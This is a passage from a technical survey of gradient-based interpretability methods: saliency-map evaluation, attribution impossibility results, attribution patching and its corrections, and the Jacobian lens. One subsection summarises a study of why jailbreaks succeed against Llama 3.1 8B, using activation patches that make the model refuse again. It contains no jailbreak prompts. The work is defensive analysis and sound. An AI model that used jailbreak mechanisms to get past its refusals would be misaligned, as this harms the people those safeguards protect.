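Researchers can check a saliency map by deleting the pixels it marks as important and seeing whether the network fails, but the result is hard to interpret. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image with the image's average colour. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network had failed largely because the images looked unlike anything in its training.

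They therefore retrained after every deletion. For each method, they computed a map for every training and test image, deleted the highest-scoring pixels, and trained five new networks from scratch. If the map had found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly. The table gives the new networks' accuracy in percent after 90% of pixels were deleted, for ImageNet and for collections of bird and food photos.

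| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| At random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Average of squared gradients over noisy copies | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |

Deleting the pixels with the highest gradients did less damage than deleting pixels at random. This was partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked gradients from most positive to most negative, so pixels with strong negative gradients counted as the least important. Ranking by the squared gradient did slightly better than chance. Averaging the squared gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image improved the results much more.

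Retraining changes the network under study, so these results don't establish that the slope at a single point is nearly useless or that slopes from its neighbourhood fix the problem. If two parts of an image carry the same information and the original network used only one, a new network can learn from the other, and deleting the pixels the original used won't lower accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for sudden drops in accuracy as the share of deleted pixels grows.

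Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more specific bias. They showed that processing finished maps without using the network or the data often improved the scores, even though it could not add information about the network. They traced the effect to blur. Blur probably helps because a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but cannot recover a whole missing region. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their most successful methods removed entire objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. Some of the gap in the table may therefore reflect the shape of the deleted area, but the test can't measure how much.

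### Adding one function to every logit

The experiments so far depend on particular images and networks. Srinivas and Fleuret also gave a short argument that applies to any classifier that computes its probabilities from logits f₁, f₂, … with a softmax:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

1. Add the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels.
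2. The new network therefore gives exactly the same probabilities as the old one, for every input.
3. The gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g.
4. We can choose g freely, so we can give any single logit any gradient we like.

Two networks with identical behaviour can have completely different logit gradients, so a saliency map built from one logit's gradient depends on more than the network's behaviour.

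In the tea-and-coffee network at h = (2, 3), the "tea" logit has slopes (3, 2) and the "coffee" logit has slopes (4, 1). Subtracting 3h₁ + 2h₂ from both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged at every h, but the slopes for "tea" become (0, 0), so its map goes blank, and those for "coffee" become (1, −1).

One remedy is to differentiate the difference between two logits, in which g cancels. The slopes of "coffee" minus "tea" are (1, −1) in both versions of the network. Another is to differentiate the logarithm of a probability:

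∇log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

For "tea", this gives about (−0.73, 0.73) in both versions. It also correctly shows that increasing h₁ makes "tea" less likely. The original "tea" logit can suggest the opposite because it rises with h₁ at a rate of 3, but the "coffee" logit rises faster.

Both remedies have drawbacks. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches one. This is another case of saturation, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can then dominate the gradient. A logit difference avoids this problem but requires choosing an alternative answer to compare against. Neither remedy protects against ripples like the one above, which can change the gradient greatly while barely changing the probabilities.

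*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) later applied such a shift to an image classifier. Maps made with Grad-CAM, a coarser gradient method, stopped locating a soccer ball when they used logits but stayed the same when they used probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) found in preliminary tests that log-probabilities and probabilities mostly gave similar maps. Logits don't always do worse, however. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods located the relevant part of an image better when they explained logits, so ordinary training evidently doesn't produce an arbitrary g.

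To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that a trained network's logits may reflect how typical an image is of each class, besides separating the classes. The gradients would then show what would make the image more typical. They trained a network to strengthen this property, and its gradients identified which pixels were unimportant to an ordinary network better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. A sensible-looking map may therefore partly describe what the class looks like, instead of how this network tells it from other classes.

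The shift argument also applies to language models. Adding one fixed vector to every row of the unembedding changes all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. The Jacobian lens computes a word's direction from that word's row, so the direction would change, but the lens would still rank words in the same order at a given activation because every word's score would shift equally.

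### What complete and linear attributions cannot determine

Many researchers responded to the weaknesses of the plain gradient with methods that also account for the network's behavior far from the input. Two popular ones are integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from a reference input to the input, and SHAP, which compares outputs with features present and absent. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on such methods from four premises.

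1. **The method is complete.** The scores of all features add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on a baseline, which is a reference input or a set of them.
2. **The method is linear.** If the network is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
3. **The class of possible networks is rich.** It includes functions that follow the behaviour in question near the input and bend freely elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this when the local behaviour is piecewise linear.
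4. **The baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood of interest.** A black image or the whole training set normally does.

A user may want to tell apart two ways the output could respond as one feature moves within a fixed range around its current value. By the theorem, no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and misses than guessing.

The proof constructs networks that have the same score but differ in the behaviour at issue. For example, two loan models might each use one feature, with the baseline at 0 and the applicant at 1. Model A's output falls from 5 at the baseline to 4 halfway, then rises through 5 at the applicant's position and keeps rising. Model B's output rises from 5 to 6 halfway, then falls through 5 at the applicant's position and keeps falling. With one feature, completeness fixes the score at 5 − 5 = 0 for both models. But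 to get a higher output, the applicant should increase the feature under model A and decrease it under model B.

The result applies to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means working out whether someone should raise or lower a feature to get a better decision. The other is checking whether a model's output depends on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. An attribution score of zero for the watermark doesn't show that the model ignores it.

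The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient isn't complete. In the loan example its values are +2 and −2, which lead to the right advice. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if the range of changes is small enough. How small the range must be depends on the network, and the gradient doesn't show it.

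A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often these methods fail on ordinary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and asked both questions about changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data with few features, but every method was near chance on images. The image test was hard because it treated each pixel as a separate feature.

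#### How direct testing escapes the theorem

The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the attribution scores alone. We can still vary the feature and run the network. To find out whether a watermark matters, Bilodeau and colleagues sample n settings of its pixels and check whether the output ever moves. For a single feature, their test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a reaction of size ε within a range δ with probability of at least

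1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is a limit on how fast the output can change. That limit matters, because it prevents a reaction from hiding in an arbitrarily narrow gap between samples. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a detection probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features: for ten pixels and similar settings, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 runs for 90%. Direct testing is therefore practical for a specific question about a few features, and much less so for an open-ended search.

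*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies to ranking features that carry overlapping information. Suppose two equally good models rely on two such features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must differ between the models, a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking must place one feature above the other. No ranking can meet all three requirements. This matters to anyone who wants an explanation to stay the same after retraining, but it doesn't prevent anyone from describing one fixed network.

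### Where gradient rankings do well

Recent results on language models are more favourable. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use gradients to score how strongly each earlier token influences the next prediction. They take the Jacobian from the vector that represents an input token to the model's final vector, and measure its strength along a chosen direction. That direction determines what the score explains:

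- **Semantic Scope** uses the unembedding row of one word, so it measures the sensitivity of that word's logit.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change to the final vector would alter the whole set of probabilities most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of the final vector itself, whose length controls how confident the prediction is.

Each needs only one backward pass. In one example, Semantic Scope traced a small Llama model's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South".

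Adding the same vector to every unembedding row shifts all the logits equally, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. This shift can change Semantic Scope, which differentiates a single logit, but not Fisher Scope, which is computed from the probabilities and the differences between unembedding rows.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, one of English stories and one of German–English translation. On the stories, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, zeroing random tokens gave a result of −0.23, where a more negative number means a larger fall. Choosing the tokens by gradient-times-input gave −1.12, and choosing them by Fisher Scope gave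 −1.17. The best of the three scopes significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Integrated gradients did better in one of the other two, and the last comparison was inconclusive.

The new methods often do only slightly better than gradient-times-input. All the gradient methods beat random deletion by a much larger margin, and they did so in every model. In this setting, local slopes clearly contain useful information about which tokens matter.

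Hooker and colleagues' objection still partly applies, since a zero vector is an unusual input and Liu and colleagues did not retrain. Gradient maps also seemed to work in the image experiments until the models were retrained. But retraining would have tested new models, and someone investigating a particular model wants to know what that model depends on. Liu and colleagues also repeated the test, replacing the zero vectors with padding tokens, which keep the text the same length.

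They argue that success on this test implies that local sensitivity is a reliable proxy for causal relevance. That is reasonable for ranking tokens in these models and tasks. A gradient ranks tokens well if it puts most of the influential ones near the top, even if it misjudges the size of every effect. Predicting how far the output will move when someone deletes a token or edits an activation is harder, because the size of the error then matters.

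## Predicted and actual effects of changing a language model's activations

Most of the saliency experiments had no known correct answer to check against. In a language model, researchers can overwrite one activation, run the remaining layers, and compare the actual change in the output with the change the gradient predicted.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that lead to different answers. One of the pairs that Kramár and colleagues used was "City: Barcelona, Country:", which continues with "Spain", and the same text with "Beijing", which continues with "China". To find out whether a component (say, one neuron or attention head at one token position) matters for the answer "Spain", a researcher takes these steps:

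1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and store the component's activation.
2. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one.
3. Let the later layers compute from the altered activation.
4. Compare the log-probability of "Spain" with its value in an ordinary run on the Barcelona prompt.

A large drop means that the component carried information that helps the model tell the two cities apart. The replacement comes from a real prompt, so it is a value the component takes in practice, while zero may not be.

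This procedure directly measures how changing a component affects the model's output, but it needs a separate run for every component. For a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla computes about 2.7 billion neuron activations, so testing each one would take about 2.7 billion forward passes.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the same effects from a gradient. Let a be the component's activation on the first prompt, a′ its activation on the second, and f the output measure as a function of that activation:

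- actual effect = f(a′) − f(a)
- estimated effect = ∇f(a) · (a′ − a)

This is the first-order formula with δ = a′ − a. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the calculation takes three passes instead of 2.7 billion.

The tea-and-coffee network shows what can go wrong. Let the output measure be the "coffee" logit minus the "tea" logit, which is h₁² + h₂ − h₁h₂. At the activation (2, 3), this measure equals 1 and its gradient is (1, −1). Suppose the second prompt produces the activation (3, 1).

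| Patch | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ only, from 2 to 3 | 1 | 2 |
| h₂ only, from 3 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 6 |

The estimate for h₂ is exact because the measure is linear in h₂ when h₁ is fixed. The estimate for h₁ is half the true value because the slope rises as h₁ changes. Patching both components has a larger effect than the two separate patches combined (6 instead of 4), because the product h₁h₂ makes the effect of each component depend on the other. A gradient can't represent this interaction, because its estimate for a joint patch is always the sum of its estimates for the separate patches.

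*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a quadratic term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and a smaller cubic remainder. Software can compute the quadratic term from one product of H with a vector, without building H itself. In the toy network, the quadratic terms for the three patches are 1, 0 and 3, which correct the estimates exactly. A large quadratic term is a sign that the estimate is unreliable, but a small one is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the second derivatives are also close to zero on a plateau.

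### Finding every component that matters

Kramár and colleagues recommend sorting the components by estimated effect and then running real patches from the top down. If the gradient overestimates a component's effect, the researcher wastes one run, but a component whose effect it underestimates may be so far down the list that nobody tests it.

Kramár and colleagues therefore scored each method by how many forward passes it took to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching did better than the alternatives they tried, such as patching components in groups and then searching within the groups that had large effects. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of web text. This is good evidence that gradients can rank components, but they did not measure how closely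 the estimated effect sizes matched the true ones.

Their improved version, AtP*, combines the attention correction described earlier with GradDrop, which addresses cancellation between paths. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

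The earlier component had a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, but its total effect was estimated at 0.01 instead of 1. If the model has 20 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any one of the other 18 gives 0.01. GradDrop adds the 20 estimates and divides by 19, which gives 0.54. That is still wrong, but it is large enough to put the component on the shortlist.

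Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation was the cause. Among the neurons that GradDrop helped most, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The cancellation also tended to depend on the particular pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs made GradDrop less necessary.

They also offer a statistical check on what the shortlist leaves out, something few other gradient methods provide. The researcher patches random subsets of the remaining components and, for each component, compares the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. The differences give an upper confidence limit on the largest effect the shortlist could have missed. The limit assumes that the effects of separate patches roughly add up, and it applies only to the prompts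 and patches the researcher sampled.

### When later components compensate

Even a real patch can make an important component look unimportant, because later components can compensate for the change. Researchers call this self-repair. Suppose one attention head adds 5 to the logit of the right answer, and a head in a later layer adds 4 only when the first head's contribution is missing. Replacing the first head's output then lowers the logit by only 1.

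Kramár and colleagues point out that activation patching can therefore disagree with the direct effect, which is what a component contributes when later components don't change. Both numbers are correct, because the model would lose 1 without the first head, and the head contributes 5 in the actual run.

An estimate from the gradient could be close to 1 or equal to 5, depending on how the later head responds. If it responds in proportion to small losses, its slope cancels most of the first head's slope and the estimate is close to 1. If it responds only when the loss is large enough to pass a threshold, the gradient misses the response and the estimate is 5. The corrections between adjacent layers described earlier were roughly proportional over a wide range, so a gradient should capture them.

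An auditor therefore can't conclude from a small patching effect that a component is unused. Patching both heads at once would reveal the backup, but a model with 1,000 heads has about 500,000 pairs to test.

### Replacing the raw gradient

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the formula of attribution patching but replaced the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the result as a gradient through a replacement model, which has the same forward pass as the original but a different backward pass. The main changes are these:

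- **Normalization:** treat the scaling factor as a constant.
- **GELU and Swish:** treat the factor that multiplies x as a constant.
- **Attention:** treat the attention weights as constants.
- **Products of two activations in gated MLPs:** halve the gradient.

The first three rules freeze the same quantities as Golden's detached Jacobian, which gets the direction of some small changes wrong. They still predict the effects of patches better than the gradient does, because patches are not small changes. In the earlier Swish example, the slope at x = −2 was −0.091 and the frozen factor was 0.119. If a patch moves x from −2 to 2, the output rises by 2. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.36, while the frozen factor predicts a rise of 0.48, which is too small but has the right sign. The frozen factor is the slope of the straight line from zero to the current point, so it reflects a longer stretch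 of the function than the gradient does.

Freezing the scale in normalization can help even more. Suppose a patch replaces the vector (5, 0) with (0, 5), and normalization rescales each vector to length 1. The output then changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The gradient at the starting point predicts (1, 1), because changing only a vector's length has no effect after rescaling. With the scale fixed at one fifth, the prediction is (0, 1), which is exactly right because the two vectors have the same length. Activations from two similar prompts often have similar lengths.

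The rule for products halves the gradient's prediction to prevent double counting. If a model multiplies two activations of 3 and 4 and a patch sets both to zero, the product falls by 12, but the gradient predicts a fall of 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Halving that prediction gives the correct fall of 12.

Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". The second prompt in each pair swapped the names. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for the raw gradient and 0.956 for RelP. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, where activations are large and normalization distorts the gradient.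 Its gains were smaller for attention outputs.

The predicted sizes could be wrong despite a correlation of 0.956, because the correlation would be 1 even if every estimate were a tenth of the true effect. The tasks were also simple, with a natural second prompt to patch from and a single token to predict. Users must also choose suitable rules for each architecture.

Raw gradients sometimes do better than they did in GPT-2 Large. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching on two models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of them, GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects of real patching. In the other, π0.5, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect for one type of perturbation than for any other, but the real effect was negative.

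*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of attribution patching's error in GPT-2 to four components. Replacing those four estimates with real patches would remove most of the error with little extra computation, if the researcher can identify the components in advance.

#### What corrected gradients still miss

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) used relevance-propagation rules to look for neurons that would make Llama 3.2 3B translate English words into French without examples. They ranked neurons in the attention heads by how much they predicted each would raise the logit of the correct French word. They sampled from the top 16 and changed each neuron's activation by its average difference between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none. Some of these neurons lowered the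 logit instead. The best strength for the change differed from neuron to neuron, and changing a neuron in one layer altered the effect of changing a neuron in another.

To solve this, they recomputed the effects at the current intervention, adjusted the set of neurons and their strengths, and repeated this for up to 50 steps. Across 12 tasks and three models, changing between 1 and 64 neurons was then usually enough to make the model perform the task. The gradients were useful for choosing each step, although a single gradient had failed to identify which neurons would help.

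### Three measurements from 2026

Three more studies compared first-order predictions with real outcomes, and their main results seem to conflict. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found errors of a few percent or less. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) found a fairly strong correlation. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in one experiment that a linear estimate was worse than ignoring the change.

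| Study | What changed | What the estimate had to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanyel and Ayvaz | Whole activation after the last layer | Average change in a logit difference | Median error of 0.05–3.8%, depending on the model |
| Kumar and Ahuja | One direction at one token, layers 3 to 27 | Change in a divergence between next-token probabilities | Correlation of 0.809 |
| Hu and colleagues | Last token's activation at layer 54 of 64 | Change in a logit difference after a patch | Mean error of 0.18, for a mean effect of 0.90 |
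| Hu and colleagues | Last token's activation at layer 32 of 64 | Whether rewording a question causes a wrong answer | AUROC of 0.683, against 0.869 without the gradient |

#### After the last layer

Tanyel and Ayvaz studied models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters on up to 90 tasks. They replaced the last layer's output activation at the last token position with the one from a second prompt. Only normalization and the unembedding come after this point, so the patched model gives exactly the same output as the original model does on the second prompt. The true effect is therefore known without running the patched model.

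They also took the gradient halfway between the two activations, which is more accurate than taking it at the start because it removes the quadratic part of the error. In the tea-and-coffee network, the halfway point between (2, 3) and (3, 1) is (2.5, 2), where the gradient is (3, −1.5). This gradient predicts a change of 3 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 6, which matches the actual change, whereas the starting gradient predicted 3.

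Ordinary attribution patching uses the gradient at the starting point. On test sets that contained every pair of prompts in both orders, its average error was about twice as large and had the opposite sign, as theory predicts. Errors for individual pairs can be larger, because part of the error changes sign when the pair is reversed and so cancels in the average.

The study's main warning is about interventions that change only part of an activation. Researchers often train a direction so that swapping only the component along it changes the model's answer. After the last layer, swapping the component along a direction trained in the standard way typically changed the output 1.6 to 3 times as much as swapping the whole activation. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so swapping the rest of the activation must change the output in the opposite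 direction.

A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let the activation change by (1, 0) between the prompts, and let the gradient be (1, 1). Swapping the whole activation changes the output by 1. Swapping only the component along the direction halfway between the two vectors changes it by 1.207, and the perpendicular component contributes −0.207. The partial swap has a larger effect because it also moves the activation along the second coordinate, where the two prompts don't differ. Changing the activation along a direction can therefore strongly affect the output even if that direction isn't where the model stores the difference between the prompts.

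First-order predictions became much weaker deeper inside the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz used gradients to predict, at each location in six small models, how much the effect of the best direction could exceed the effect of swapping the whole activation. These predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the excess that trained directions achieved. At 4,894 of about 18,000 locations, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly by changing where the model attended. When they held the attention weights fixed, ordinary swaps of the whole activation kept 90% of their total effect, but the trained directions lost 58% of their excess. Freezing attention, as RelP does, therefore seems to be a reasonable approximation for ordinary swaps but a poor one for trained directions.

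#### Rewritten questions

Hu and colleagues tested whether a gradient could predict real mistakes. They took 399 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly and used six rewordings of each, such as versions with an irrelevant detail added. The model got 193 of the 2,394 reworded questions wrong.

The linear estimate started from the margin, the gap between the logit of the right answer and that of a wrong one. It used the gradient at layer 32 and the change in the last token's activation to predict how much of the margin the rewording would remove. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, was 0.683, where 0.5 is chance. The original margin alone scored 0.869, although it contains no information about the rewording. The estimate almost never predicted a margin below zero, so taken literally, it missed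 nearly all the failures.

A second experiment helps distinguish between the possible reasons. Hu and colleagues used layer 54 and 601 reworded questions from a reading and reasoning test. They measured the effect of rewriting the whole prompt and the effect of replacing only the last token's activation. The table gives the average absolute effects in logits.

| Quantity | Average size |
|---|---|
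| Effect of rewriting the whole prompt | 1.15 |
| Effect of patching the last token at layer 54 | 0.90 |
| Error of the gradient in predicting the patch | 0.18 |
| Error after averaging the gradient along the path | 0.13 |
| Difference between the patch and the rewriting | 0.39 |

The gradient's average error was about a fifth of the average patch effect, which is tolerable for many purposes. But the patch was a poor substitute for rewording the prompt, because rewording also changes the activations at earlier tokens, which later layers use. This discrepancy was larger than the gradient's error, and predicting the patch's effect perfectly would not have removed it. It probably also explains part of the failure at layer 32, although the linearization in that experiment also had to approximate 32 layers.

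The gradient at layer 54 helped rank rewordings by how likely they were to cause failures. Adding it to a predictor based on the margin and the size of the activation changes raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 1.000, though only 14 rewordings caused failures. Computing the gradient required the original question and the correct answer, which a monitor for a deployed model usually wouldn't have.

#### Jailbreaks

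A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, tries to explain why a particular jailbreak worked by finding a few changes to the model's activations that make it refuse again. Each change moves one token's activation towards its value on the plain, refused request, but only along one direction from a sparse autoencoder. LOCA uses the gradient to predict how much each possible change would reduce the divergence between the two prompts' next-token probabilities. It makes the change with the largest predicted reduction, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

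The researchers compared the predicted and actual effects of 20 patches on each of 200 jailbreaks, at seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation across all 28,000 patches was 0.809, so a straight-line fit to the predictions would account for about 65% of the variation in the actual effects. The largest errors were at layer 3, the earliest tested, and the predictions were much better by layer 7.

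This is a good result for a raw gradient in the middle of a network, but the setting was favourable. Each patch changed a single direction at a single token, and LOCA took a new gradient after every patch. The comparison also covers only patches selected using the gradient, so we can't tell from it how many effective patches were missed.

### Conditions for an accurate estimate

Kramár and colleagues expect gradient estimates to be more accurate for neurons and attention heads than for whole layers, because replacing a layer's entire output is a larger change. They recommend real patching for layers, which are usually few enough to test one by one. When they use gradients for neurons, they take the activation after the neuron's nonlinear function instead of before it, which leaves one fewer nonlinearity to approximate. But how much the size of a change matters depends on how much of the network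 follows it. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced whole activations and still got accurate predictions, because so little of the network remained after that point.

Later layers usually give better estimates for the same reason, as in Llama and Qwen, but the robot model π0.5 is an exception. For most types of perturbation, its estimates tracked the effects of real patching fairly well in early layers and increasingly underestimated them in later ones. Anyone using the method on a new model should therefore run some real patches at each depth of interest.

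The accuracy of a gradient's prediction also depends on the output measure. A difference between two logits is a linear function of the final logits, while a log-probability adds a softmax, which can saturate. Gemma-2 models add another nonlinearity by capping their logits with a tanh function. In Gemma-2-9B, the largest effect Tanyel and Ayvaz found for a single direction exceeded the first-order maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none once they removed the cap. Gradients are even less accurate for a divergence from the model's original output. The divergence starts at its minimum, where its slope is zero, so a gradient predicts that no patch will have any effect.

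Predicting whether an answer will flip is harder than predicting a change in logits, because the acceptable error depends on how far ahead the right answer is. An error of 0.18 logits is harmless when the right answer leads by 5 logits, but it can reverse the prediction when the lead is 0.1.

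## How the Jacobian lens turns averaged derivatives into words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages derivatives over about a thousand unrelated texts and uses the result to translate a middle-layer activation into a ranked list of words. It uses the same averages for every prompt, whereas attribution patching uses the gradient from one prompt to predict the effect of changing that prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens on 6 July 2026, interprets the top-ranked words as those the model is disposed to say, now or later.

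### From derivatives to a ranked list

Gurnee and colleagues carry out the first three of these steps once for each model, and the last two for each activation they want to read:

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and store the residual-stream vector at every layer and position.
2. For a middle layer ℓ, compute the Jacobian from the vector at position t to the final vector at position t′, for every t′ from t onwards.
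3. Average these Jacobians over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts that resemble the model's training data. This gives one square matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer.
4. Multiply a new activation h from layer ℓ by J_ℓ, then apply the model's own normalization and unembedding, as though the result were a final vector.
5. Sort the vocabulary by score and read the top entries.

In symbols, with W_U for the unembedding matrix:

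J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The tea-and-coffee network illustrates the whole procedure. At the activation (2, 3), its Jacobian has the rows (3, 2) for "tea" and (4, 1) for "coffee". At (1, 1), the rows are (1, 1) and (2, 1). Averaging the two Jacobians gives (2, 1.5) for "tea" and (3, 1) for "coffee". Applied to (2, 3), the averaged matrix scores "tea" at 8.5 and "coffee" at 9, the same order as the network's actual logits (6 and 7). Applied to (1, 3), it scores "tea" at 6.5 and "coffee" at 6, which reverses the order of the actual logits (3 and 4). The averaged slopes come from other activations, so the scores they produce need not match the network's output at this one.

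The average includes later positions because models often retrieve information before they need it. In "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model may retrieve "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although the next word is "plays". Derivatives to later positions can connect the activation at "Jordan" to "basketball".

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many texts to isolate the model's general tendency to output a word. The Jacobian from a single text mixes that tendency with how the model is using the concept in that text. Results were broadly similar when they took medians instead of means, used only the current position or only later ones, or held attention patterns fixed. Their default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

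Building the lens takes one backward pass per text for each component of the final vector. For a model with 5,120 components, 1,000 texts would require about five million passes, which the software runs in batches. But a lens built from only 10 texts did better than the older lenses, and adding more texts improved it modestly. Once the matrix is built, reading an activation takes very little computation.

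### J-lens vectors and J-space

The lens assigns each vocabulary token a direction in activation space, its J-lens vector, which is the token's row in the product W_U J_ℓ. The token scores highly when the activation has a large component along this direction. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the score of a token w before the softmax:

score(w) = ⟨J_ℓᵀ Γ u_w, h⟩ / r(J_ℓ h)

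Here u_w is the token's row of the unembedding, Γ contains the learned multipliers of the final normalization, and r is the scale the normalization divides by. The angle brackets denote a dot product. Since r is the same for every token, it does not affect the ranking.

There are far more J-lens vectors than dimensions. Qwen3.6-27B, for instance, has 248,320 vectors, one per token, and 5,120 dimensions. With unrestricted weights, the vectors can usually be combined to produce any activation, so saying that an activation is made of them would mean little. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of activations that can be made by combining a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. Geometrically, J-space is a collection of cones, one for each choice of vectors.

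Finding an activation's J-space component gives a different list of words from sorting the scores. Suppose the J-lens vectors in a two-dimensional model are (1, 0) for "hot", (0, 1) for "drink" and (0.8, 0.6) for "tea". The activation (1.6, 1.2) scores 2.0 for "tea", 1.6 for "hot" and 1.2 for "drink". But the activation is twice the "tea" vector, so a decomposition that allows one vector returns "tea" alone. "Hot" and "drink" score well only because their vectors overlap with the "tea" vector.

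In real models, the ranked list and the decomposition can differ a lot. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) compared them for concepts that Qwen3.6-27B needed in a set of tasks. The rank correlation between a concept's weight in the decomposition and its position in the list was only 0.24, and the weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. A word's high rank is therefore weak evidence that the activation's J-space component includes that word.

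Both lists contain only single tokens, so concepts with longer names appear as fragments. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, "photosynthesis" appears as "phot".

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The J-lens refines an older method, the logit lens, which multiplies a middle-layer activation directly by the unembedding. This is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, as though the remaining layers did nothing. The logit lens works reasonably well near the end of the network, where little computation remains and the residual stream already resembles its final state.

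*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) proposed training a correction for each layer instead. The tuned lens is an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) trained to reproduce the model's final prediction from the middle-layer activation. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, it predicted the output better than the logit lens.

A lens that predicts the output well can be worse at showing intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate step was "Mars". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but only fragments such as "valea" before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onwards, with "Mars" lower.

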